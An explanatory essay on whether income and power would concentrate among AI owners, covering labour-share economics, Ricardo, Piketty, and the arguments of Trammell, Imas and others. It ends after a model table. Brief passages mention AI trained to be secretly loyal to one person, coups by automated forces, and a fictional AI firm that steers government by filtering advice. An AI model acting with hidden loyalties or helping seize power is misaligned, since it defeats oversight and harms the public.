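# Would economic and political power follow the ownership of AI?

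## What the scenarios claim and the terms needed to judge them

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do any work a person can do. Most people live by selling their work, and firms and governments depend on it, so economists and AI researchers have begun to ask who would hold income and power if the companies succeeded. Some answer that the owners of the AI would collect nearly all income and eventually rule. David Ricardo published a version of this worry in 1821. Recent versions are often stories about the near future.

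One of these is the story of Apex AI, which Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, wrote for *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The story is fictional, and Hadshar had no real company in mind. In 2029 Apex, an American firm, builds an AI that does AI research as well as human scientists, and each generation then speeds up work on the next. Rivals, some of them Chinese, are months behind. The US government, afraid of losing to China, puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex 60% of the computing power behind American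 AI, but the proposal fails after the council's economic models forecast collapse without the merger. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. Apex's executives could seize the council, but they don't need to, because their systems draft the proposals, weigh the options and filter the news.

Money matters less in this story than one might expect. The AI companies still pay their taxes, so the council can afford to support the unemployed, but the executives gain control over advice.

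Without its particulars, the economic argument behind scenarios of this kind has five links:

1. Machines replace human work.
2. The income that employers used to pay as wages goes to the owners of the machines.
3. The owners stop needing other people, whether as workers or as customers.
4. Ownership narrows to a few people, or to one company.
5. Those few turn economic control into political control.

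Each link can fail while the others hold. Machines might take over most of today's jobs, but wages might not fall if people spend their new wealth on things they want a person to make. Income might go to owners who still have to sell to everyone else. The owners might not need anyone, but there might be tens of millions of them through pension funds. A handful of trillionaires might still pay taxes and lose political fights.

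Even if one link in the chain fails, the end point is still possible, because there are other ways to reach it. 80,000 Hours lists two, seizing institutions with AI's help (for example, in a coup by automated forces) and interfering with what people know. The experts Hadshar consulted disagreed about which route matters most. Even Apex skips a link, since its executives never have to do without customers on their way to the top.

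### Capital, labour and their shares

Capital means everything productive other than human work, such as machines, buildings, software, chips and robots. In a barber's shop, it is the chair and the scissors, an example from the economist Philip Trammell in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after automation.

After the shop has paid its suppliers, the rest of its takings goes to people either for working or for owning something. The labour share is the fraction that goes to people for working, and the capital share is the rest. If £1,000 a week is left and the barbers take home £600, the labour share is 60%, roughly the figure the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives for whole economies over hundreds of years. Because the labour share is a ratio, it can fall while wages rise. If the £1,000 becomes £2,000 and wages rise to £800, the barbers are better off, but the labour share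 has dropped to 40%.

As capital accumulates, whether its share of income rises or falls depends on how well it can replace workers. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, as Trammell points out, so adding more hammers lowers what each hammer can earn and raises what workers can earn. Capital and labour are gross complements if adding capital lowers the capital share, and gross substitutes if adding capital raises it. Robots that do whole jobs unaided are closer to gross substitutes, because each additional robot can work without a person to operate it.

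An invented example illustrates the difference. A town has a fixed workforce and 100 machines, and the machines' owners collect £400 of every £1,000 of income. The number of machines then doubles.

| | Total income | To machine owners | To workers | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 machines | £1,000 | £400 | £600 | 40% |
| 200 machines, gross complements | £1,250 | £310 | £940 | 25% |
| 200 machines, gross substitutes | £1,360 | £660 | £700 | 49% |

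The figures are rounded and come from a textbook formula, income = 1,000 × (0.4k^r + 0.6)^(1/r), where k is the number of machines relative to the start and r is 1 minus 1/σ. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily machines and workers can replace each other. They are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The complements row uses 0.5 and the substitutes row uses 2. Wages rise in both rows. Gross substitution alone reduces workers' share of a growing total, but wages fall only if machines also take over workers' own tasks at lower cost.

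Full automation is the extreme of that process, in which machines can do every task people do at lower cost, including building more machines. People might still work, because some goods are human-intrinsic, meaning that buyers want a person to have made or delivered them, as with a live concert. Trammell therefore uses a weaker test, which requires only that every human-made good have a machine-made alternative close enough to keep spending from shifting heavily to the human version. Definitions like these can move a forecast by decades. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. The survey predates the advances of 2026, so both dates may now be too late, but they are 69 years apart for two questions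 that sound alike.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally people share something, from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If the richest tenth of a country holds 85% of its wealth, and wealth is split evenly within that tenth and within the rest of the population, the Gini is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. According to Trammell, the American Gini for wealth is also about 0.75. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies, of which the richest 1% of households own 54% and the poorest half own 1%. If wages dwindled and income followed ownership, incomes would be at least as unequal as wealth is now, unless governments intervened.

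### Owners, controllers and what stays scarce

Owning AI is different from controlling it. Shareholders have a claim on a company's profits, while executives decide what it builds and what its AI is trained to do. A government can overrule both, and in the Apex story it takes charge of laboratories that it does not own. Someone who saves for a pension through an index fund owns small stakes in several AI companies but has no say in any of them. Mark Zuckerberg has both a stake in Meta and control of it. Patel remarked that a controlling shareholder could have the company pay out its wealth as dividends, but that Zuckerberg would rather it built data centres.

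Automation could further separate control of AI from ownership of it. Executives today need staff who will cooperate with them. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours expects AI to replace more and more employees inside AI organisations too, which would leave very few people in control. It may also become possible to train a system to be secretly loyal to one person, so that shareholders would own it but someone else would control it. So far, researchers have produced only basic hidden aims of this kind, which are easy to detect.

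Full automation would leave some things scarce, even if it brought the post-scarcity that some people hope would make all this matter little. Post-scarcity is a state in which machines make food, medicine and most other things so cheaply that nobody need go without. There would still be only one most beautiful beach in the world, and Trammell imagines quadrillionaires bidding for it, though land and other natural resources, excluding urban land, now earn only about 5% of world income. Only one person can have the highest status in a town. Human attention stays scarce because people have a fixed number of hours, and some buyers care whose hours they get. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, described to Patel an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they valued it much more highly if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there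 were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot and the price of the AI print did not change.

Political say is scarcer still, because a larger share for one person is a smaller share for somebody else, however much the machines produce.

### Four outcomes that often pass for one

Writers on this subject use "concentration" for at least four things. One is high inequality, meaning that income or wealth is very unevenly spread. High inequality can coexist with competition among thousands of firms, if the same few people hold the shares, and with democracy. Trammell gives 0.63 as the highest income Gini on record, for South Africa in 2014, the same year the country held a free general election.

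Monopoly concerns a single market, so it may have little effect on the distribution of income across the economy. In another of Trammell's examples, two private firms produce 60–80% of America's carrots, but this barely affects income distribution because carrots earn so little of total income. A monopoly on AI would matter far more if AI came to earn most of the world's income, but its effect on inequality would still depend on who held the shares.

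A self-sufficient owner has machines that supply everything the owner wants, including more machines, without selling to other people or using their labor. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional case in which private robot fleets mine and manufacture enough by 2029 to keep building more robots, and the companies later enlarge the fleets beyond anything the outside economy demands. The story ends in a war that kills most people, but the self-sufficiency comes first and does not depend on the war. A self-sufficient owner need not be a monopolist, since a dozen could exist side by side.

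Rule by a few, or extreme power concentration, means that a very small group makes all the important decisions about the future. It doesn't require poverty. Hadshar described a gentler scenario in an interview with 80,000 Hours, in which elections continue, the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins, and voters are content because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else believes. Market-share figures for AI companies are therefore useful for judging claims about monopoly, but almost no help in judging whether a few people rule.

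### Ricardo and the steady labour share

In 1819 Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to say that he had been wrong, and he supported his new view with an example.

In an example of Ricardo's, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 spent on wages each year. The workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the wage fund and leaves £2,000 of profit. One year the capitalist sets half the workers to building a machine, so the year ends with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessaries. After taking the usual £2,000 of profit, the capitalist is as rich as before but has just £5,500 left to pay wages. Profits can continue at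 £2,000 a year even though more than half of the demand for labour has gone. Ricardo asked what it would matter to the capitalist whether total output was worth £3,000 or £15,000. His example already contains the third link of the modern argument in outline.

He did not conclude that governments should discourage machines. He thought that inventions arrive gradually in practice, that cheaper goods would let the rich save more and hire again, and that a country that resisted machinery would drive its capital abroad. This reassurance rested partly on the premise that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". In a private letter of the same year, he wrote that if machines could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour.

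Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that events probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery, though nobody has found the moment when it happened. When machines took over cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century, cheap yarn created a boom in handloom weaving, and displaced spinners moved into it. Then power looms arrived, and handloom weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Prosperity spread more widely only after about 1850. By then industry was creating new kinds of task, and Acemoglu and Johnson stress that workers also needed the power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than a tenth of British men could vote.

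As Imas told Patel, Ricardo was right that machines would take over the jobs that earned money in his day. But he didn't foresee that as manufactured goods became cheap, people would spend the savings on services, which needed workers.

Over the long run, the share of total income paid as wages stayed roughly stable. The economists Grossman and Oberfield write that the labour share in American non-farm business remained between 63% and 65% for more than a century. In Britain, the labour share was about 60% in the mid-eighteenth century and approached 70% in the 2000s, according to the historical series used in Kushnarev's *Labour market concentration since the British Industrial Revolution*.

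The labor share has been less steady recently. In the United States it began to fall around 2000, and *Productivity and Costs* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) put it at 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2024) documents declines in other countries too, but Britain's share has risen by 5 to 6 percentage points since 1996, according to the Office for National Statistics (2024). Economists dispute how much of the American fall is real. Part of it may come from a change in how statisticians count spending on software and other intellectual property, and Grossman and Oberfield cite studies in which the share stays within its historical range after accounting for equipment wearing out. Either way, the fall began two decades before modern chatbots, so it isn't by itself evidence of AI's effects.

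The standard explanation for why the share held for so long is that production needed both capital and labour, so spending on them rose together. Grossman and Oberfield add two slower forces. Inventors look for ways to use less of whichever input is scarce, and workers move into occupations where labour is scarce. Trammell's explanation to Patel bears most directly on AI. He points out that people still add value somewhere along the chain that runs from a product back through the machines that made it and the machines that made those. For American computers and electronics, capital's part of the whole chain has stayed at around 50%. In that sense nobody has yet fully automated anything, and the two centuries of steady shares all come from economies in which capital still needed workers.

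## Whether income would move from workers to owners

So far, as capital has accumulated, each machine has earned less and workers have earned more. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel illustrate this with a desert where a few people own all the oases and live well by selling water. If one of them digs another oasis, that owner earns more and slightly lowers the price for the rest. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have many times as much water to sell, but the price has fallen so far that together they earn less than they did at the start. The benefit goes to the people who drink the water, and workers have been in roughly that position for two centuries.

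The outcome depends on how fast the price falls. If doubling the water supply cuts the price by more than half, the owners as a group lose by digging. If the price falls by less than half, they gain, and can keep gaining. The debate over labour's share of income under full automation is about which case would hold for machines, and for how long.

### A hundredfold rise in capital

The textbook formula behind the earlier example of a town and its machines is the constant-elasticity production function. Its general form is

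Y = A[αK^r + (1 − α)L^r]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Y is total output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the general level of technology. The capital weight, α, sets capital's share at the starting point. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution. Albrecht (2026) gives an example in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2.

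If firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, capital's share of income is αK^r / (αK^r + (1 − α)L^r). Suppose α is 0.35, L stays at 1, and capital grows from 1 to 100. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, r is −1 and K^r falls to 0.01, so capital's share falls from 35% to 0.0035 / (0.0035 + 0.65), or about 0.5%. If the elasticity is 2, r is 0.5 and K^r rises to 10, so the share rises to 3.5 / (3.5 + 0.65), or about 84%.

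| Elasticity | Total income (start = 100) | Earnings per machine (start = 100) | Capital share (start = 35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 153 | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 501 | 5 | 35% |
| 1.2 | 766 | 12 | 54% |
| 2 | 1,722 | 42 | 84% |

Earnings per machine fall in every row. At an elasticity of 0.5 they fall so far that a hundred machines together bring in about 2% of what one machine used to. At 2 they fall by a little over half, and the owners' total income rises more than fortyfold. (Wages rise in every row too, but wage levels are a separate matter from shares.)

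An elasticity of substitution between capital and labor only slightly above 1 is enough for most income to eventually go to owners. How soon this happens depends on how fast capital grows. Capital that grows by 3% a year takes about 156 years to multiply a hundredfold, while capital that grows by 30% a year takes less than 18. So the same elasticity could matter little in a slow-growing economy but cause an upheaval in a fast-growing one.

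σ is constant in the formula. This is a serious limitation here, because people who expect full automation to move income to owners think that σ itself would change.

### Piketty and the evidence from the past

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars, taxes or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings, so they own an ever larger part of the capital. But this widens the gap in incomes indefinitely only if capital's share of income does not fall as capital accumulates. Piketty thought that share tended to rise, in effect claiming that capital and labour have been gross substitutes for hundreds of years.

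Trammell and Patel think this is wrong about the past, citing a good deal of evidence. A review by Knoblach and colleagues (2019) covers 2,419 estimates of the elasticity, from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. For the American economy at least, the finding that capital does not easily replace labour is very robust. Studies of single firms and industries support this, since they show that returns on capital fall quickly when more of it becomes available. Comparisons between countries also support it, since among countries that use the latest technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.

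They also look at what inventors have chosen to work on. Imagine a firm with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that do the same work. Making the robots 1% more efficient is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient, so a firm that could replace workers freely would put its research into the robots. Historically, inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour limited production. If capital could have grown without more workers, each technical advance would have raised the growth rate permanently. The richest economies have instead grown at a fairly steady pace for centuries.

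Piketty's evidence is an anomaly in Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since. If capital and labour were complements, scarce capital should have taken a larger share of income, but its share dipped. Trammell and Patel offer several explanations. Governments regulated capital heavily at the time, and consumers may have shifted towards goods that take less capital to make. They also cite Rognlie (2014), who found that the puzzle disappears after leaving out housing and accounting properly for wear and for changes in the price of equipment. One disputed episode in two countries doesn't outweigh several independent lines of evidence, so Trammell and Patel have a much stronger case about the past.

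Computing is an extreme example of the old pattern. The world's stock of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, according to work by the economist Chad Jones that Patel described. Trammell's gloomy version of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, is that "every 18 months, the value of computation halves". Patel suspects that AI is now reversing this. An H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips have appeared since. Patel thinks this is because the same chip is more valuable when it runs smarter models. That may be right, but a shortage during a building boom would also raise rental prices.

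Like the steady labour share, the 2,419 estimates come from economies that still needed workers, so they can't show whether σ would stay low under full automation. If anything, they make the change look larger, because full automation would remove the force that, according to Piketty's critics, has kept wages' share of income up, whereas on Piketty's account it would continue the past trend.

### When machines can run themselves

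Suppose one robot can do whatever one worker can do, at the same pace. A town with 100 workers and 100 such robots has the equivalent of 200 workers, and the robots' owners collect half of what the town pays for work. With 9,900 robots, the owners collect 99%. This would happen even if no worker were worse than a robot at anything. Trammell compares it to the world's non-Italians together earning more than the Italians. Unlike people, robots that can build robots can multiply as fast as their owners want to invest. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the share paid to robot owners to rise to 100%.

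Albrecht accepts that the capital share might rise a long way but doesn't think the labour share would fall to zero. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, that would require capital to grow without limit, and people stop adding capital once the return no longer covers depreciation and rewards them for waiting. He puts the reward for waiting at 3 to 5% a year. Depreciation matters more, because the progress that makes AI good at replacing workers also makes last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, people will keep adding it only while the return is above about 33%, however much they already have.

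Suppose that the elasticity in the production function is 2, that machines start out earning 15% a year, and that owners need 8% to cover wear on the machines and compensate them for waiting. Once capital has grown about thirteenfold, the return falls to 8% and investors stop adding machines. The capital share settles at about 66%. Albrecht thinks an outcome like this, with a share of perhaps 50 to 80%, is a real possibility that Trammell and Patel left out. It would still break with two centuries of history, but workers would keep a substantial income.

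A good deal depends on how quickly machines can copy themselves. If a robot and its share of the factories, mines and power stations behind it can build one equivalent robot a year, capital returns about 100% a year before wear, three times Albrecht's hurdle, and a shortage of labour never slows growth. If the same job takes five years, the return is 20%, and growth stops once returns fall to that hurdle. Nobody has measured how long it would take, because the machines don't exist yet. Land and energy might also run short eventually. Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to natural resources in the very long run, but the owners of land and mines would receive it, not workers.

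Albrecht's more important point is that a machine's return depends on what consumers will pay for its product, and they may not pay much for the trillionth semiconductor.

### Goods that need a person in them

If people tire of machine-made things but still want some things from one another, income could flow back to workers even when machines can do every job. Trammell wrote the clearest version of this objection to the earlier essay himself, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). It starts from a formula for how well off a person is, which economists call a utility function:

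u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods the person gets, and L is the quantity of human-intrinsic goods. Machine-made goods can add at most 10 points of wellbeing, and human-intrinsic goods at most 1. The first machine-made good is worth ten times as much as the first human-intrinsic good, and a person can live very well on machine-made goods alone. Trammell chose these numbers so that nobody could object that the model assumes a strong taste for human work.

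Buyers spread their money until an extra pound is worth the same to them whatever they buy, so prices are proportional to the value of one more unit. One more machine-made good is worth 10e^(−K), and one more human-made good is worth e^(−L). Machine-made goods can multiply, but the number of people can't grow as fast, so we hold L at 1.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Worth of one more machine-made good | Worth of one more human-made good | Share of spending that goes to people |
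|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

In the bottom row, human work accounts for about 6% of people's wellbeing but 99% of their spending. This can happen because prices depend on what one more unit is worth, not on what all the units are worth together. Most people in rich countries would miss tap water far more than concerts, yet they spend more on an evening's concert than on a month's drinking water. Any formula in which the benefit from machine-made goods levels off at a ceiling gives the same result.

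Under the same formula, human work is a luxury. When K is 5, L is 1 and the average budget is 1, a machine-made good costs about 0.1 and a human-made good about 0.5. A person with a budget below 0.38 buys no human-made goods, while a very rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on them. So growth that made everybody richer would also shift spending towards human work.

In almost all standard models of automation, labour's share of income goes to zero, and Trammell thinks the models' simplifications make this objection easy to miss. They usually have a single product that is used both for consumption and as new machines, so labour can stay scarce only if building machines still requires people, which is implausible. In Trammell's version, machines build machines without help, and people are needed only at the point of consumption. Most models also assume that the rich and the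 poor split their spending among goods in the same proportions, which rules out luxuries.

### How much people pay for the human touch

Imas thinks this kind of preference is already visible in what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on a person being involved. His evidence includes the art-print experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, which he summarised in *What will be scarce?*, an essay MIT FutureTech posted in April 2026. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of a print made by a person and 21% to the value of one made by AI. He told Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the AI prints, so the written figures show a smaller difference between human and AI prints.

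Imas thinks this is because people see anything made by AI as reproducible, whatever the seller says about the number of copies. This fits experiments that Imas and Kristof Madarasz published in 2023, in which people would pay more for an object the more other people were barred from getting it. Their willingness to pay roughly doubled when they learned that a random group would be excluded. Participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off. The desire to have what others can't is hard to satisfy by making more of everything, and Imas expects it to take up a growing part of spending as people get richer. But that spending doesn't have to go to human work, since a private beach or a patented drug can exclude people just as well.

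Other studies vary only the label on a work. According to the literature review in *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people like a painting less when they believe a machine made it, and find it less beautiful, less profound and worth less, even when they say they can't tell the difference. Researchers at Columbia Business School found that participants valued art labelled as AI-made 62% lower. Human-made art gained value only when it appeared beside AI art, which might be the norm if AI art becomes widespread. It is less clear whether people act on these tastes. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a person or by an AI, and their results suggest that the bias people say they have may not predict what they pay.

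Artists are a small part of Imas's case. Machines could take over a doctor's insurance forms and calls to drug companies, but the doctor would keep a job if patients would still pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person. Imas would also include teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hospitality workers, and he counts nearly 50 million Americans in sectors like these. He points to Starbucks, which automated more and more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop.

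Imas argued more broadly, in discussing Ricardo, that cheaper manufactured goods left people with money to spend on services. The economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri found that rising incomes account for most of the shift in spending from food to manufactured goods and then to services. Imas expects AI to shift spending further, toward things in which a person is part of the product.

Hospitals employ nurses partly because patients want them and partly because no machine can yet turn a patient over in bed. The employment figures don't show how much each reason matters, so it's hard to say how much the 50 million jobs prove. The Starbucks example has a similar problem, because its customers were comparing baristas with today's machines. The case for a large relational sector depends on people still paying a premium for human work once machines are as good at everything else, and on their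 paying it for nurses and teachers as well as for one-off works of art. Imas says that labour's share of income may fall, but that people's work could still be a substantial part of the economy.

### Other things that stay scarce

Trammell's first answer in the Forethought essay is that people could spend their money on scarce things other than human work. These include minerals, natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, goods under patent, and inventions too new for mass production. Mining is now 1.2% of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6%. On those figures, performers are no closer than miners to dominating the economy, though including Imas's nurses and teachers would change the comparison.

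Some machine-made goods hold their value because people use them against each other. If an army's chances depend on its share of all the tanks in the world, one more tank is worth 1% of the total when there are 100 tanks and half a percent when there are 200. Doubling the number of tanks halves the value of each, so total spending on tanks stays the same as they get cheaper. In other contests, spending could fall or grow. Spending on lawsuits would fall if, beyond a certain point, more legal work stopped affecting the verdict. Military spending could grow if the larger force almost always wins once armies are big enough, because each side then has reason to keep spending however much it already has. Trammell also lists hacking, marketing and religious or political persuasion as contests. A single contest in which spending kept growing would be enough for the labour share to go to zero.

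Time is a different sort of limit. Watching a person perform takes an hour that somebody could have spent on something else, and the something else keeps improving. Trammell writes this as

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

where L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human-made experiences and N is the quality of machine-made ones. When machine-made goods are plentiful, an hour with the machines is worth about N and an hour with a person is worth 1. If N is 0.9, people spend all their time on one another. At 1.1 they spend none, even if the human version is free. The abruptness comes from the simplicity of the formula, but the effect is familiar. Trammell notes that riders who prefer a driverless Waymo would turn down a free Uber. A driver adds little to most journeys, though, and the argument is weaker for the company of a friend or a therapist, where the time spent together is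 the thing people want.

### New things to want

Trammell's most important reply is that new inventions can raise the ceiling. In the formula that favoured workers, machine-made goods could never add more than 10 points of wellbeing. Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 making the same kind of argument: people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, but a song always takes a singer, so they'll end up spending nearly everything on songs. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of world spending, because inventors came up with cars and smartphones, and no number of horses makes up for not having those.

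Soft drinks are a smaller example. Coca-Cola's owners can limit its supply to whatever quantity is most profitable, which puts them in a stronger position than workers have ever been in. But their original drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, because rivals kept inventing other drinks.

For labour's share to fall towards zero, the ceiling would have to rise fast enough that each doubling of capital adds more wellbeing than the last. This is because the amount people spend on machine-made things is proportional to the wellbeing that a given percentage increase in capital adds. If each doubling adds the same amount, labour's share stays constant, and if each adds less, the share rises towards 1. The table compares the original formula with two others in which machines do the inventing and buyers pay for it. In one, wellbeing from machine-made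 things grows with the logarithm of capital, so every doubling adds the same amount. In the other, it grows with the square root of capital.

| Capital (K) | Labour share, fixed ceiling | Labour share, logarithm | Labour share, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 27% | 19% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 27% | 7% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 27% | 2% |

The preference for human work is the same in all three columns. Trammell's forecast depends on AI continuing to invent things that very rich people strongly want. He expects this because of the long record of new goods and the enormous number of possible inventions. If ideas get harder to find, he expects a larger share of capital to go into research, where it would still earn income for its owners.

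Some modern evidence comes from Hubmer (2023), who studied American spending on 362 kinds of goods. He found that capital goods have been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods and that richer households spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive things. Both forces favour workers in Trammell's formula. The labour share fell anyway, because new technology kept creating more uses for capital. Imas reads the same study as support for his view that growth shifts demand towards labour, even if technology lowers labour's overall share.

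They also disagree about craftsmen. Weavers and cabinet-makers lost out to factories, but Imas points out that most households at the time were poor, so they bought cheap machine-made shirts whatever they felt about weavers. The test of whether people prefer handmade goods will come when shirts cost almost nothing. As evidence for his view, he cites what billionaires buy now, such as handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell replied in a comment below Imas's essay that the spending of a very rich person in medieval England would have been a poor guide to that of an ordinary American today, who is richer than most medieval people but can buy thousands of things that no medieval lord could. By that argument, billionaires' spending shows what people buy when they have more money but the same goods to choose from, whereas AI would change which goods are available.

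### Whose tastes would count

An economy follows the preferences of the people who have the money. Trammell put a case to Patel in which two people start out equally rich. One soon has enough of what machines can make. The other wants to explore the universe, or to turn their own head into what Trammell called a galaxy brain, and never has enough. The second person saves more and in the long run owns most of the wealth, so the capital share of the whole economy approaches the capital share of that one person's spending, which is 1. (How fast saving would concentrate wealth is a question of its own.)

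The Forethought essay gives a version with a philanthropist who values each additional happy artificial mind equally and uses machines to create as many as possible. For this person, the value of one more machine never falls. A single such owner could in principle drive the labour share to zero, even if everybody else spent all their money on concerts. Two owners competing to be the richer could do the same.

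Imas replied that if most people tire of machine-made goods, building more machines becomes less profitable, so the rich have less reason to invest and will consume more, partly by hiring people. Lower returns would discourage owners who invest to get richer, but not the philanthropist, who wants the machines' output for its own sake. Imas also suggested that evolution might strengthen the taste for human company, since people who have it are more likely to find a partner. Trammell thought reproduction might matter little if the rich could live forever.

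Even if human work kept some share of total income, that might not change much about who holds economic power. Trammell points out that labour's share could settle above zero but below 5%, or stay higher only because a handful of entertainers earned enormous sums. In either case, nearly all workers would receive a far smaller share of total income than they do now.

Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to choose between these outcomes. He suggested offering people the same service in two forms, one fully automated and the other with a single task left to a person, and measuring how much more they would pay for the second. Repeating this across medicine, teaching and the other relational jobs would let economists measure that difference instead of guessing at it. Patel objected that economists can't ask people how much they would pay for machine-made goods that don't exist yet, and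 according to Trammell, those goods would decide the outcome.

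## Whether owners of AI would still need customers

Many people think that if most income went to the owners of machines, the owners would ruin themselves, because firms sell to the public and most of the public lives on wages. Martin Ford, an American author, argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* that people who depend on jobs "are the same individuals who buy the products produced", so an economy built on mass markets must decline once machines take most of the jobs. Imas quotes this passage in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* and then tests the idea. In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026), Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, counted about $3.2 trillion of AI deals in the first half of the year. He regularly asks people who work on AI who will buy it all after the layoffs, and says they have no answer.

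If the objection is right, the third link in the chain fails, and owners have a selfish reason to make sure everyone else has money. But the objection combines three claims, and some could be true without the others: total output would fall, the firms that now sell to the public would lose their markets, and owners could never do without other people. Shops could close while output grew. Owners could also suffer a slump for some years and still end up not needing anyone else.

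### Why each firm would automate anyway

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why companies might keep replacing workers even if they see the danger of losing customers. A firm that replaces its workers keeps the whole saving, but the loss of those workers' spending falls on every firm they used to buy from.

Suppose ten equal firms sell to the same town. Each pays its staff £500,000 a year and could replace them with machines that cost £400,000. The staff spend all their wages in the town, where the firms make 30p of profit on every pound of sales. If one firm replaces its staff, the ten firms together lose £150,000 of profit. That firm bears only £15,000 of the loss and saves £100,000, so it goes ahead, and so do the other nine. Each then saves £100,000 but loses £150,000. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do,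 yet all end up worse off when everyone does so. In the paper's model, this happens even though every firm can see the fall in demand coming.

But the trap depends on the price of the machines. If they cost £100,000 instead of £400,000, each firm saves £400,000 and still loses £150,000, so the owners gain even if all ten automate. With a profit margin of 30%, owners as a group lose only if the machines cost more than 70% of what the staff did. The better and cheaper AI becomes, the weaker the owners' collective reason for restraint. The basic version of the paper's model also assumes that firm owners spend nothing on the firms' products, and any spending by owners would make up part of the loss.

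### A model in which the customers vanish

*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) works out which owners would be worse off without their customers. In its model, all goods are ranked from necessities to luxuries, and people buy one of each, starting with the necessities, until their money runs out. People who become poorer therefore stop buying the luxuries at the end of their list altogether.

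Firms can make each good in two ways. Anyone can use the old method, which costs c_O per unit. One owner per good can also use a modern method that costs only c_N per unit. That owner charges c_O, the highest price that keeps out rivals using the old method. The modern method needs a fixed number of skilled staff however much the firm sells, so it is profitable only for goods with a large market. These staff are also the middle class who buy the higher-ranked goods.

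AI then does the skilled work for almost nothing. Skilled wages disappear, and everybody earns the same income, l, from unskilled work. Makers of necessities gain, because they no longer pay skilled staff and still sell to the whole population. Makers of luxuries save on staff too, but nobody can afford what they sell.

Now let the government tax profits at a rate t and pay everyone an equal sum, z. Saint-Paul's formula for the range of goods that people buy, j, takes three steps, with the population counted as 1:

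1. People have l + z to spend and each good costs c_O, so j = (l + z) / c_O.
2. Each good in that range earns a profit of c_O − c_N, so the tax raises z = t(c_O − c_N)j.
3. Substituting the second equation into the first gives c_O·j = l + t(c_O − c_N)j, and therefore j = l / (c_O(1 − t) + t·c_N).

Suppose the old method costs 1, the modern method costs 0.5 and everyone earns 1 from unskilled work. The last column shows one luxury firm, whose product is ranked 1.3 on the list.

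| Profit tax | Range of goods bought | Payment to each person | All owners' profit after tax | Luxury firm's profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

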